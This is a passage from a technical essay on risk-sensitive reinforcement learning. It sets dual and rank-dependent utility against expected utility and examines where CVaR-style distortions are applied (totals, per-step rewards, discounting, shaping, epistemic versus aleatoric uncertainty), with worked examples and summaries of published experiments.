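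$$X \succ Y \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha F_X + (1-\alpha)F_Z \succ \alpha F_Y + (1-\alpha)F_Z, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The case for the axiom is simple. If Z comes up, the choice between X and Y made no difference, and if it does not, the agent has the gamble it prefers. (Dynamic programming, which builds a plan backward from its last step, needs a condition of this kind.)

Yaari dropped this requirement and imposed independence on mixtures of payments. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, write the two axioms in matching form, so that the second is the first with quantile functions in place of cumulative ones:

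$$X \succ Y \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha F_X^{-1} + (1-\alpha)F_Z^{-1} \succ \alpha F_Y^{-1} + (1-\alpha)F_Z^{-1}$$

In terms of the gambles themselves, this is comonotonic independence. Suppose that ranking the possible situations by payoff gives the same order for X, Y and Z (ties allowed). If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a portfolio of X and Z to a portfolio of Y and Z in the same shares.

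The restriction to a common order matters because Z might otherwise insure against X. Let a Yaari agent with f(p) = p³ choose between a sure 15 and a bet of 100 on heads, which it values at 12.5. It takes the 15. Suppose it must then hold half of its choice together with half of a second bet:

| Second bet | Half the sure 15, half the second bet | Half the bet on heads, half the second bet |
|---|---|---|
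| 100 on heads | 13.75 | 12.5 |
| 100 on tails | 13.75 | 50 |

The preference stays the same if the second bet is on heads but reverses if it is on tails, because the two bets together then pay 50 for certain.

The corresponding axiom for rank-dependent utility with a curved u applies when two gambles give the same outcome in some event. Changing that outcome in both must not reverse the preference between them, as long as the situations have the same order, from worst outcome to best, under every gamble involved. Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds under expected utility, is the same axiom without the ordering condition. The rank-dependent axiom is therefore strictly weaker than the sure-thing principle, while Yaari's axiom is neither weaker nor stronger than independence.

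Quiggin's first version was more restrictive. He applied independence only to 50–50 mixtures of rank-ordered gambles, which forced f(1/2) = 1/2. Under that condition the only concave h is h(t) = t, so the original theory excluded CVaR and every other spectral measure except the mean. Later versions dropped the restriction. Quiggin says his original derivation also contained mistakes, which he and Peter Wakker corrected in a 1994 paper.

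The dual axiom and a few milder ones are enough to produce the distorted expectation. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński consider a complete and transitive ranking of bounded gambles that never ranks a gamble lower for having higher quantiles. If the ranking is also continuous in the Wasserstein distance W₁ and satisfies dual independence, then it follows the integral of F⁻¹ with respect to some continuous increasing function w. Value at risk does not meet these conditions because its distortion function jumps.

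### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. The last column shows the expected worst of three draws from each gamble, in millions. This is the gamble's value to a Yaari agent with f(p) = p³.

| Gamble | Payments in millions | Mean | Value with p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 with 10%, 1 with 89%, 0 with 1% | 1.39 | 0.974 |
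| C | 1 with 11%, otherwise 0 | 0.11 | 0.0013 |
| D | 5 with 10%, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The agent chooses A over B and D over C. No expected-utility agent can do both, whatever its utility function. Preferring A to B means

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

once the shared 0.89 u(1) is gone from both sides. Preferring D to C gives the same inequality with the sign reversed.

In both pairs, the agent can accept a chance of getting at least 1 million that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a 10 percent chance of 4 million more. The cubic agent values that 10 percent chance at 0.004 in both pairs. But lowering the chance of at least 1 million from 100 to 99 percent reduces the gamble's value by 0.0297, while lowering it from 11 to 10 percent reduces it by only 0.0003. The comonotonic axiom permits this pattern because the gambles do not all rank the situations in the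 same order. C pays 1 in the event where B pays nothing, and nothing in the 89 percent event where B pays 1.

Mild distortion is not enough to produce the Allais pattern when utility is linear. With f(p) = p², a gamble's value is the expected lower of two independent draws. B is then worth 1.02 million, so the agent chooses it over the sure million.

### Are utility and distortion equivalent?

In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues call utility functions and distortions "two fundamentally equivalent approaches to risk-sensitivity" and credit Yaari with showing that the two functions are inverses. The Allais example counts against the claim of equivalence, but the inverse relationship does hold for some gambles.

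Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and u is scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The gamble's expected utility is p, so an expected-utility agent finds it as good as a sure payment of u⁻¹(p). A Yaari agent finds it as good as a sure payment of f(p). If f is the inverse of u, the two agents assign the gamble the same value for every p.

The cubic f, for instance, pairs with the cube-root utility u(x) = x^(1/3). The two agents assign the same value to any gamble between a prize and nothing, so both value a 50 percent chance of 100 at 12.5. Adding 100 to both outcomes raises the Yaari agent's value to 112.5 and the cube-root agent's to 144.3. In the Allais table, they assign the same values to A, C and D but differ on B, which is worth 1.19 to the cube-root agent.

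They also invest differently. Suppose each agent has 100 in cash and is offered a bet on a coin flip that pays back six times the stake or nothing. Both agents value staking everything at 75, so both would refuse if they had to stake all their cash or none. If they can choose the stake, the cube-root agent bets 63. The Yaari agent bets nothing, because the value it assigns falls linearly from 100 to 75 as the stake rises from 0 to 100.

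Expected utility and distorted expectation agree on all gambles only if the agent is risk-neutral. A distorted expectation rises by c when every outcome rises by c, and it doubles when every outcome doubles. If an expected-utility agent's certainty equivalents always rise by c when every outcome does, its utility function must be linear or exponential. With exponential utility, certainty equivalents don't always double when every outcome doubles, so the utility function must be linear. The agent therefore ranks gambles by their mean, and the matching distortion function is h(t) = t.

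The theories do share a mathematical structure. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński derive both from the same theorem about separating convex sets, applied once to probability distributions and once to quantile functions. Dabney and colleagues go on to correctly describe the choice between the theories as one between invariance to mixing with random events and invariance to mixing outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with equivalence. Since most returns in reinforcement learning have many possible values, replacing a distortion with its inverse utility function would generally change the agent's behavior.

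### Where the match with REU stops

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a summary of her 2013 book, Buchak (2017) lists utilities, probabilities and risk attitudes as the three components of rational decision-making. A distortion-based agent has a close but inexact counterpart for each.

The probabilities in REU are the agent's own degrees of belief. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, describes the theory's decision weights as subjective probabilities that the risk function r modifies. Quiggin and Yaari instead began with gambles whose probabilities are given. A distributional agent is closer to their case, since it estimates how often each return follows an action and then treats the estimate as given. The distorted expectation does not reflect how much experience the estimate is based on.

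A more general model does separate the two. In *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, Van Oosten and Wang (2025) apply a distortion function to a capacity, a function that assigns each event a likelihood without requiring the likelihoods of separate events to add up. For events with known probabilities, the capacity equals the probability, and the model reduces to rank-dependent utility. Van Oosten and Wang note that Buchak proposed her own axioms for the same model in 2025.

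Reward is not necessarily utility, either. Decision theorists infer u from an agent's preferences among gambles, whereas a designer writes the reward function directly, often using a convenient measure such as a game score. An agent with only a distortion is a Yaari agent if return is a quantity like money. But if the designer has set the rewards so that the return measures how good the whole episode is, the return is itself the utility, and the same agent has the full form of REU. The formula is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which reading is right. Under either reading, prospect theory also requires someone to choose a reference point, the return that counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

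Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, explains that Buchak offers REU as an account of ideal rationality rather than a description of how people choose. Philosophers dispute whether it succeeds. In Buchak's theory, r belongs to the agent whose choices are being assessed. In a reinforcement learning system, a designer sets h and may pick whichever setting gives the highest average score after training. The designer may therefore be risk-neutral about the results even though the agent refuses gambles with a higher mean.

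## Which quantity the risk measure is applied to

A designer who has chosen a distortion function must still decide which random variable to distort. For an agent that maximizes the mean, this decision often makes no difference, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[R_t]$$

An agent that maximizes expected return can add up expected rewards one step at a time, replace a random reward with its average, or subtract a baseline that its actions do not affect, without changing how it ranks policies. With a distorted expectation, any of these steps can change the ranking.

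### One hundred steps

Suppose a policy earns a reward on each of 100 steps, and the rewards are independent and normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Their undiscounted total is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. For a normal variable, CVaR at level 0.1 is 1.755 standard deviations below the mean.

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 100 rewards | 100 | 10 | 82.5 |
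| Average of 100 rewards | 1 | 0.1 | 0.825 |
| One reward | 1 | 1 | −0.755 |
| Sum of the 100 separate CVaRs | | | −75.5 |

An agent that sums the separate CVaRs would rather earn nothing at all than follow this policy, although the chance that the total falls below zero is less than 1 in 10²³. The sum of −75.5 is what the CVaR of the total would be if all 100 rewards rose and fell together. Adding up risk step by step therefore leaves out the way good and bad luck cancel over time. For any spectral risk measure the sum can only err on the cautious side, by the diversification rule for sums. (Nested risk objectives, which apply the measure at every step to the value of everything that follows, are a different construction.)

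By contrast, the CVaR of the average reward is 0.982 over 10,000 steps and approaches the mean as the number of steps grows. If the average converges to its mean, an agent that applies CVaR to its long-run average reward is risk-neutral.

### From the start or from the current state

The risk measure could be applied to the return of the whole episode or to the return from the agent's current state onward. Suppose an episode begins with a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing, and the agent then chooses between a sure loss of 1 and the gamble from earlier sections, which pays −10, 0, 5 or 20. The gamble's CVaR at level 0.25 is −4, so an agent that considers only the return from its current state takes the sure loss after either flip. For the whole episode, the worst quarter of outcomes is the worst half of those in which the flip paid nothing. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages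 0, so gambling after a bad flip gives the episode a CVaR of 0, compared with −1 for the sure loss.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, connect the two returns through a running record of past reward, which they call the stock. If G_t is the return from step t and C_t the stock at that step, then

$$C_t + G_t = \gamma^{-t}(C_0 + G_0)$$

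The factor γ⁻ᵗ does not affect how a distorted expectation ranks actions, but it can matter for other objectives, such as keeping the return close to a target.

Applying the risk measure to the return from the start of the episode suits a designer who cares only about the episode's total, but the best action may then depend on what has already happened. Applying it to the return from the current state is easier because C51, QR-DQN and IQN already estimate that return's distribution, but the designer gives up direct control over the risk of the whole episode.

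### Penalizing uneven rewards

Some designers do care about single steps. A bank checks its trading positions every day, so it may reject a strategy with violent swings even if the yearly profit is certain. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, had such cases in mind when they defined reward volatility, the variance of one reward drawn at a random time, with earlier times more likely because of discounting:

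$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - J)^2\right], \quad J = \mathbb{E}[R] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G_0]$$

The paper's agent maximizes J − λν², where ν² is the reward volatility. The paper compares two paths that both have a return of exactly 0, but the rewards along one are ten times as large. The return variance is 0 for both, while the volatilities are 1/γ and 100/γ. If the more volatile path had a slightly higher return, an agent that penalized return variance would always take it, but one that penalized volatility might not.

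Low volatility also limits the return variance, which is at most ν²/(1 − γ)². This bound can be very loose. For an infinite sequence of independent rewards with variance 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000, while the actual variance is about 50.

In a simulated portfolio task, Bisi and colleagues found that penalizing volatility gave almost the same trade-off between mean return and return variance as penalizing return variance, with lower volatility. They also trained agents to trade the S&P 500 on daily prices from the 1980s to 2019, and their main algorithm achieved better combinations of return and volatility than an agent that applied an exponential utility function to each reward. They left testing on new market data to future work.

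The per-step objective is popular largely because it is easy to optimize. Expanding the square gives

$$J - \lambda\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R^2] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[R])^2$$

The squared mean (E[R])² in the last term is the only part that is not an ordinary mean. It equals the maximum of 2y E[R] − y² over y, reached at y = E[R]. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore alternate between setting y to the current policy's average reward and training the policy with any risk-neutral algorithm on the modified reward r − λr² + 2λyr.

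The experiments applied this to TD3, a risk-neutral algorithm, on eight simulated robot tasks with random noise added to every action. The score was the mean minus the variance of the return over 100 episodes. The modified version beat plain TD3 on six tasks and the method of Bisi and colleagues on seven. Three older methods that directly penalize return variance learned almost nothing, except for one method on one task.

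Lowering the risk often lowered the mean return too. On three of the tasks, the variance fell by 88 to 98 percent and the mean return by 44 to 55 percent. Variance is in squared units, so it can dominate the mean in a score like this when returns are large. But the ratio of mean to standard deviation, which has no units, also improved on six tasks.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, argue that per-step variance is a poor substitute for return variance. In their maze, each step gives a reward of −1, and a detour that avoids a square with a random reward always reaches the goal. Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 leaves the detour's return variance at 0 but increases its per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4, which makes this safe route look riskier. The modified reward of Zhang and colleagues can also turn the goal reward into a penalty. With λ = 0.1, a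 reward of 20 becomes −20 + 4y, and y is often negative early in training. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, this modification kept the agent from reaching the goal.

One proposal is to go back to the whole return and penalize its Gini deviation, which is half the expected absolute difference between two independent returns. The mean minus the Gini deviation equals the expected value of the lower of the two returns, so this objective is the power distortion risk measure with η = −1.

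### Tasks that never end

An agent that runs indefinitely has no final total. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, apply the risk measure to the long-run distribution of single rewards instead. For CVaR at level τ, their algorithm estimates the τ-quantile q of that distribution and trains on the modified reward

$$\tilde R = q - \frac{1}{\tau}\max(q - R,\, 0)$$

whose mean equals the CVaR when q is correct.

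The test environment has two states. The red state gives a reward of about −0.7 every time. The blue state gives about −1.0 or −0.2 with equal chances, which is better on average. When τ was lowered from 0.9 to 0.1 at step 50,000, the agent switched from the blue state to the red one, as intended.

Whether red is the cautious choice depends on whether the risk measure is applied to a single reward or to the total. At level 0.1, the CVaR of one reward is −0.79 in the red state and −1.07 in the blue. For the total of 100 independent rewards, it is about −71 in the red state and −67 in the blue, so an agent that applied CVaR to the total at the same level would stay in the blue state.

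Rojas and Lee argue that discounted returns are unsuitable for endless tasks, since even with γ = 0.999 a reward 6,000 steps away has almost no weight. This objection applies to measuring risk from a fixed start, but it is weaker for an agent that re-evaluates future rewards from each state, because distant rewards gain weight as the agent approaches them.

### Separate costs and baselines

A designer can also keep harm out of the reward and apply the risk measure to a separate cost. Suppose a delivery robot usually earns 10 and damages nothing, but with probability 0.1 it takes a reckless shortcut, earning 50 and causing damage of 30. If the designer subtracts damage from earnings, the outcomes are 10 and 20, and CVaR at 0.1 is 10, which leaves out the shortcut because its outcome is the better one. If the designer applies CVaR at 0.1 to the damage alone, treating high values as bad, the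 result is 30.

Keeping the cost separate stops the agent from offsetting harm with reward. The designer must then set either a limit on the cost or a penalty weight for it, and the agent remains risk-neutral about reward unless the designer applies a separate risk measure to it. Ávila Pires and colleagues allow vector rewards, so one component can record the cost, and they list constraint satisfaction among the applications.

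Measuring performance relative to a baseline does not change the ranking of policies if the baseline is a fixed number. A random baseline is different. Let a market rise by 20 or fall by 10 with equal chances, and compare holding the market with a sure gain of 2:

| Policy | CVaR at 0.5 of the gain | CVaR at 0.5 of the gain minus the market's |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | −10 | 0 |
| Sure gain of 2 | 2 | −18 |

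The market is better by 3 on average in both cases. A relative objective suits a fund manager whose employer compares results with an index, but it assigns no risk to copying the baseline, however badly the baseline performs. It also requires more information, because the separate return distributions of a policy and its baseline do not determine the distribution of their difference.

### Rewards recorded as averages

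A reward of 0 or 10 at even odds has a CVaR of 0 at level 0.5. If the environment's designer replaces the reward with its mean, 5, the CVaR becomes 5. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers routinely make this replacement by writing the reward as a function of state and action when it also depends on the next state.

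In one example, a shop can stock two units. It starts empty and orders two for a total of 8, then sells none, one or two at 8 each, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The real reward is −8, 0 or 8, while the simplified reward is always 0. Future returns still vary with the stock left over, but the return distribution no longer includes the immediate gain or loss.

Replacing a random reward with its mean preserves the expected return but can change the return distribution, and therefore the value of a risk measure. One fix is to treat each transition, together with its reward, as a state of a new decision process. Every reward is then a fixed function of the new state, and the return distribution stays the same. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) gives a version of this construction for fixed-length episodes. C51, QR-DQN and IQN avoid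 the problem as long as they train on observed rewards. A learned reward model can reintroduce it, because a model trained with squared error predicts the mean.

### Discounting

Discounting can change an agent's preferences even under the mean, by favoring early rewards over late ones. Under a distorted expectation it also limits how far luck can average out. Compare the earlier 100-step policy with one that earns a sure 0.7 per step:

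| Discount factor | Mean of the random policy | Its CVaR at 0.1 | Return of the sure policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 82.5 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The mean favors the random policy at every discount factor, but CVaR favors the sure policy when the discount factor is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues note that practitioners often train on a discounted return because it works better, even when they care about the undiscounted total. For a risk-averse agent, training on the discounted return can change how much risk is acceptable.

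### The agent's own randomness

If a policy picks actions at random, its return distribution includes that randomness. Consider a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.25 and 6 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 3 at level 0.5, but if an agent flips a fair coin to choose between them, its return has a CVaR of 2.25. Under a spectral risk measure, the value of a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of its components' values.

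Averaging the two actions' CVaRs would give 3 and leave the agent's coin flip out of the risk. Likewise, QR-DQN assumes that the agent will take its best action from the next step on, so its distributions omit the random actions the agent takes to explore. An algorithm that estimates the return distribution of the policy it follows includes these random actions, and may learn to avoid states where one would be disastrous.

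Randomizing can help under a risk-seeking distortion. Suppose an agent values the average of its best half of outcomes and can choose between a sure 3 and a gamble that pays 6 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. Each option is worth 3, but a coin flip between them is worth 3.75. This is a counterexample to Rojas and Lee's theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal for their long-run objective. In their proof, they treat the risk of the overall reward distribution as an average of separate risks for each state and action. The conclusion still holds for CVaR, because mixing reward distributions cannot raise CVaR above the highest CVaR among them.

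### Reward shaping

Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, they assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

If the final potential is zero, every return from a given starting state shifts by the same constant, −Φ(S₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a random starting state, the shift differs between episodes. The mean still ranks policies as before, but CVaR over all episodes may not, because shaping can push the returns from one starting state into the lower tail.

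Potential-based shaping can change per-step risk even when the start state is fixed. Suppose that the first step of an undiscounted episode pays nothing and leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the second step pays 10 from either state. If the two states have potentials of 5 and −5, and the start and end have potentials of 0, the shaped rewards are 5 and then 5, or −5 and then 15. The total is still 10 either way, but the sum of the per-step CVaRs at level 0.5 falls from 10 to 0.

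## Which kind of uncertainty gets distorted

An agent's uncertainty about its return can be aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the environment or the agent's own policy, or epistemic, which comes from not knowing how the environment works. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an action pays 0 or 100 on the flip of a fair coin. The agent's estimate of the chance of winning has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 flips and half a point after 10,000. But the next return is still 0 or 100, so a correct return distribution stays just as wide.

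### A disaster the agent has not met

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in 99 percent of trials and −100 in the rest. Its CVaR at level 0.05 is −19.2. After 50 trials, about 60 percent of agents (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605) have only seen rewards of 1, so their estimated CVaR is 1 at every level. A more risk-averse distortion doesn't help them, because it can only reweight outcomes that the estimated distribution contains.

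Another 31 percent of agents have encountered the disaster once. They estimate its probability at 2 percent and the CVaR at −39.4, so they are too cautious. Most agents therefore treat the action as riskless, and most of the others treat it as twice as dangerous as it is, even though all of them use the same risk measure.

An agent can do better by tracking its uncertainty about the disaster's probability. If it starts with a uniform prior over that probability, 50 safe trials leave it expecting the disaster with probability 1/52, and its CVaR is about −38. With a prior equivalent to one disaster in 100 earlier trials, the CVaR is about −12. The estimate depends heavily on the prior, and someone must first tell the agent that a loss of 100 is possible.

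### Estimation error in the learned quantiles

The learned distribution isn't a clean measure of aleatoric uncertainty either. A network's quantiles contain errors from function approximation, from bootstrapped targets and from inputs unlike its training data. Write the network's i-th quantile as yᵢ = mᵢ + eᵢ, where mᵢ is the average over all networks that fit the data about equally well and eᵢ is this network's deviation. The expected variance across one network's quantiles is then

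$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_i(y_i)\right] = \mathrm{Var}_i(m_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_i(e_i)\right]$$

The last term is never negative, so on average the spread overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) proves that this estimate is biased. The spread also misses some epistemic uncertainty, because an error that moves every quantile by the same amount leaves the spread unchanged.

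In trained agents, these errors can outweigh any real differences in risk. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, audited 33 agents trained with QR-DQN, C51 or IQN on three simplified Atari games. Prasad ran 2,000 simulations from saved game snapshots for each of the two best actions in each audited state. The audit then measured the Wasserstein distance between the two actions' return distributions and subtracted the difference between their means. The result is zero when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, in which case no distortion can reverse their ranking. If one action returns 0 or 10 with equal probability and the other always returns 4, the result is 5 − 1 = 4.

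In the 2 percent of states where the networks predicted the largest such trade-offs, the simulations refuted 40 to 95 percent of them, depending on the game and algorithm. Across all 1,617 audited states, the simulations confirmed no trade-offs after correction for multiple testing. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every simulation gave the same return, but the network still predicted a range of returns for both actions. QR-DQN did learn real risk in a corridor task with gambles of known size, where the audit confirmed the trade-off in 143 of 147 states and the other four contained no gamble.

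Unlike epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink with experience, the false trade-offs in Breakout were just as common after 3 million training steps as after 500,000. Networks trained from different random seeds produced different ones. Acting on the learned CVaR had mixed results. In the flagged states where the actions' true CVaRs clearly differed, choosing by QR-DQN's CVaR at 0.1 gave the safer action 81 percent of the time in Breakout, compared with 44 percent for the mean. In Seaquest, the figures were 34 percent and 63 percent. Prasad knows of no earlier audit of individual states, so the result needs replication, especially in games with more real risk.

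### Where the distortion can go

An agent that represents its uncertainty about the environment as a set of possible models can apply a risk measure in several places. For example, suppose two actions each give a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, as far as the agent can tell. The first action's reward depends on a fair coin flip each time. The second action gives the same reward every time, but the agent considers two models equally likely, one where that reward is 0 and one where it is 10.

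| Where the agent applies CVaR at 0.5 | Coin flip | Fixed, unknown payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 | 5 |
| Within each model, then averages over models | 0 | 5 |
| Across models, to each model's mean | 5 | 0 |
| Within each model, then across models | 0 | 0 |
| To the outcomes of all models pooled together | 0 | 0 |

Researchers have tried all of these.

### Two variances from two networks

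Clements and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training two networks, A and B, to predict the same quantiles:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}_i\,(A_i - B_i)^2, \quad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i(A_i, B_i)$$

Suppose the true return is always 5, and for four quantiles network A outputs 5, 4, 6 and 5 while network B outputs 4, 5, 5 and 6. The variance of each network's outputs is 0.5, which looks like risk. But the covariance between the two networks' outputs is 0 and half their mean squared difference is 0.5, so the method correctly attributes all the variance to ignorance.

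The UA-DQN agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from an action's mean. It then adds random noise in proportion to the epistemic uncertainty, so that it tries unfamiliar actions more often. The resulting score is not in general a distorted expectation.

The agents were tested on a 2-by-5 grid beside a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, reaching the goal gave +10, and on the ledge, wind blew the agent off with probability 0.05. The ledge route had an expected return of 4.8, and the safe route always returned 4. Over 30 training runs, QR-DQN fell most often. A risk-averse agent that used a single network's variance eventually learned the safe route, but the covariance version learned it sooner and fell least often.

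Both networks train on the same bootstrapped targets, so an error in those targets affects both and counts as aleatoric. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term measures uncertainty about the one-step target rather than the total return. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) still uses their decomposition, generalized to an ensemble (a group of networks trained on the same task). But *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that there is no explicit evidence that uncertainty estimates concentrate as data accumulate for a common kind of ensemble, DQN with bootstrapped data and random prior functions.

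### Ensembles of return distributions

SENTINEL, the system of Eriksson and colleagues, trains four C51 networks, each on a random third of the agent's experience. It computes the CVaR of each network's return distribution and then applies a second risk measure across the four results, which they call composite risk. With equal weights, CVaR at 0.25 across four networks is just the lowest of the four values. (SENTINEL also weights the networks, to give less influence to those far from the ensemble average, although the printed formula gives them more.)

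They tested it on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles, over 20 runs:

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at 0.25 | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51, risk-neutral | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 |
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 |
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
| SENTINEL, additive risk | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
| SENTINEL, composite risk | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |

Additive risk here amounts to averaging the four networks' CVaRs, and it did no better on crashes than ignoring risk. Crashes fell when the agent also applied a distortion across the networks. That second distortion might have been enough by itself, but the comparison did not include an agent that applied CVaR only across the networks' means, or one that pooled the four distributions and applied a single CVaR. The comparison therefore shows that aversion to disagreement between the networks helped, but not whether the agent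 needed two separate risk measures.

An ensemble would not have helped the agents that never experienced the 1 percent disaster, because all four networks would have learned only from safe trials. Even if the disaster had occurred once, each network would have had a two-thirds chance of not receiving that trial, and all four would have missed it 20 percent of the time. Averaging networks did not eliminate the false trade-offs in Prasad's audit either. Averaging five networks reduced the share of the strongest trade-offs that simulations refuted from 95 to 57 percent in Asterix, but only from 100 to 98 percent in Seaquest.

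A method that needs less computation leaves the return distribution unchanged and adjusts the CVaR level. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) train one network to imitate another with fixed random weights and use its error u to measure how unfamiliar a state is. The CVaR level is e⁻ᵘ, so an error of 0 makes the agent risk-neutral and an error of 2 makes it average the worst 14 percent of returns. The agent therefore relies most on the tail of its return distribution in unfamiliar states, where that tail is least trustworthy. On a simulated four-legged robot whose mass and friction changed between episodes, the final return was at least 14 percent higher than with a risk-neutral agent or any of three fixed CVaR levels. On a hopping robot, the method only matched the best fixed level.

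### Distorting over models of the environment

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible environments and updates it as it acts. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes a policy's mean return in each possible environment and applies CVaR to those means. This makes the agent averse to uncertainty about which environment it is in, but neutral toward the randomness of returns within each environment.

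Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply a single CVaR to the pooled returns of episodes, each played in a model drawn from the prior. They show that this CVaR equals the mean return against an adversary with a limited budget. The adversary can raise the probabilities of bad models and of bad transitions within a model, but the product of these factors along any history can be at most 1/α. At α = 0.03 the limit is about 33, so an adversary that makes a model ten times as likely can raise the probability of a history within that model by at most a further factor of 3.3.

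In one test, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. The chance of winning is unknown, with a prior mean of 10/11. If the agent treats this mean as the true chance, the probability of six straight losses is about one in 1.8 million. Under the full prior, which gives some weight to games that are nearly always lost, the probability is 1.9 percent.

| Agent | CVaR at 0.03 | Mean |
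|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, full prior | 0.00 | 59.4 |
| CVaR at 0.03, prior replaced by its mean | 0.00 | 15.7 |
| CVaR at 0.03, full prior | 9.98 | 10.0 |

The agent in the middle row gave up most of the expected winnings without gaining any protection. The successful agent hardly bet at all. In a second test, a car chose between four types of road with unknown travel times. Optimizing CVaR at 0.2 raised the CVaR from 21.5 to 27.8 but lowered the mean from 50.2 to 38.3. Planning takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must recompute its beliefs at every node of a search tree.

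*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies a similar idea to offline learning, where a policy can exploit a model's errors far from the recorded data. The algorithm trains an ensemble of models and simulates short rollouts in them, making worse next states more likely at every step. If each model's prediction is normal with standard deviation σ_A, and the models' means vary with standard deviation σ_E, the variance of the next state's value is proportional to σ_A² + σ_E². A risk-averse agent therefore avoids both noisy actions and actions on which the models disagree. In a one-step example, optimizing the ordinary objective gave the action 1, which lay outside the data. The action 0.4 had the best mean within the data, but its outcomes were noisy, so optimizing CVaR at 0.1 gave −0.35 instead.

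Queeney and Benosman apply risk aversion to uncertainty about the model but not to chance. From each observed transition, they create five altered versions, changing each coordinate's movement by up to 20 percent, and apply Wang's distortion to the five resulting value estimates. They tested this on five simulated robot tasks with a limit on unsafe behavior, in environments altered after training. The trained policies met the limit in 80 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for standard safe training. Plain averaging over the same five versions reached 74 percent, so considering several models accounted for 23 points of the gain and the distortion for 6. A designer sets the size of this uncertainty and more training data would not reduce it, so it is not epistemic in the usual sense.

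### One risk attitude or two

Rigter and colleagues argue for treating both kinds of uncertainty alike because a bad outcome is equally bad whatever caused it. Their example is an automated taxi that arrives very late because of some combination of unknown traffic conditions and unlucky traffic lights. Treating both kinds alike also means the agent does not have to separate them, which the networks in Prasad's audit could not do reliably.

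The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also depend on the choice of model. The next card from a shuffled deck is random in a model that ignores the order of the deck, and fixed but unknown in a model that includes it. An agent with the same attitude to both kinds of uncertainty values a bet on the card the same way in either model, but an agent with a different attitude to each may not. Buchak's REU uses the agent's own degrees of belief as probabilities and also applies one risk function to both kinds.

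The case for separate risk attitudes toward the two kinds of uncertainty is strongest when a policy will run many times. Rigter notes in his thesis that chance variation then averages out, which makes it natural to be neutral toward it. Over 100 runs, the total from the coin flip between 0 and 10 has a mean of 500 and a CVaR at 0.5 of about 460. The total from the fixed, unknown payment is either 0 or 1,000, and its CVaR is 0. But part of this disagreement is about which quantity to distort, because a single CVaR applied to the total of all 100 runs already distinguishes the two actions. An agent that can switch actions after seeing the first payment also faces less risk from the unknown one.

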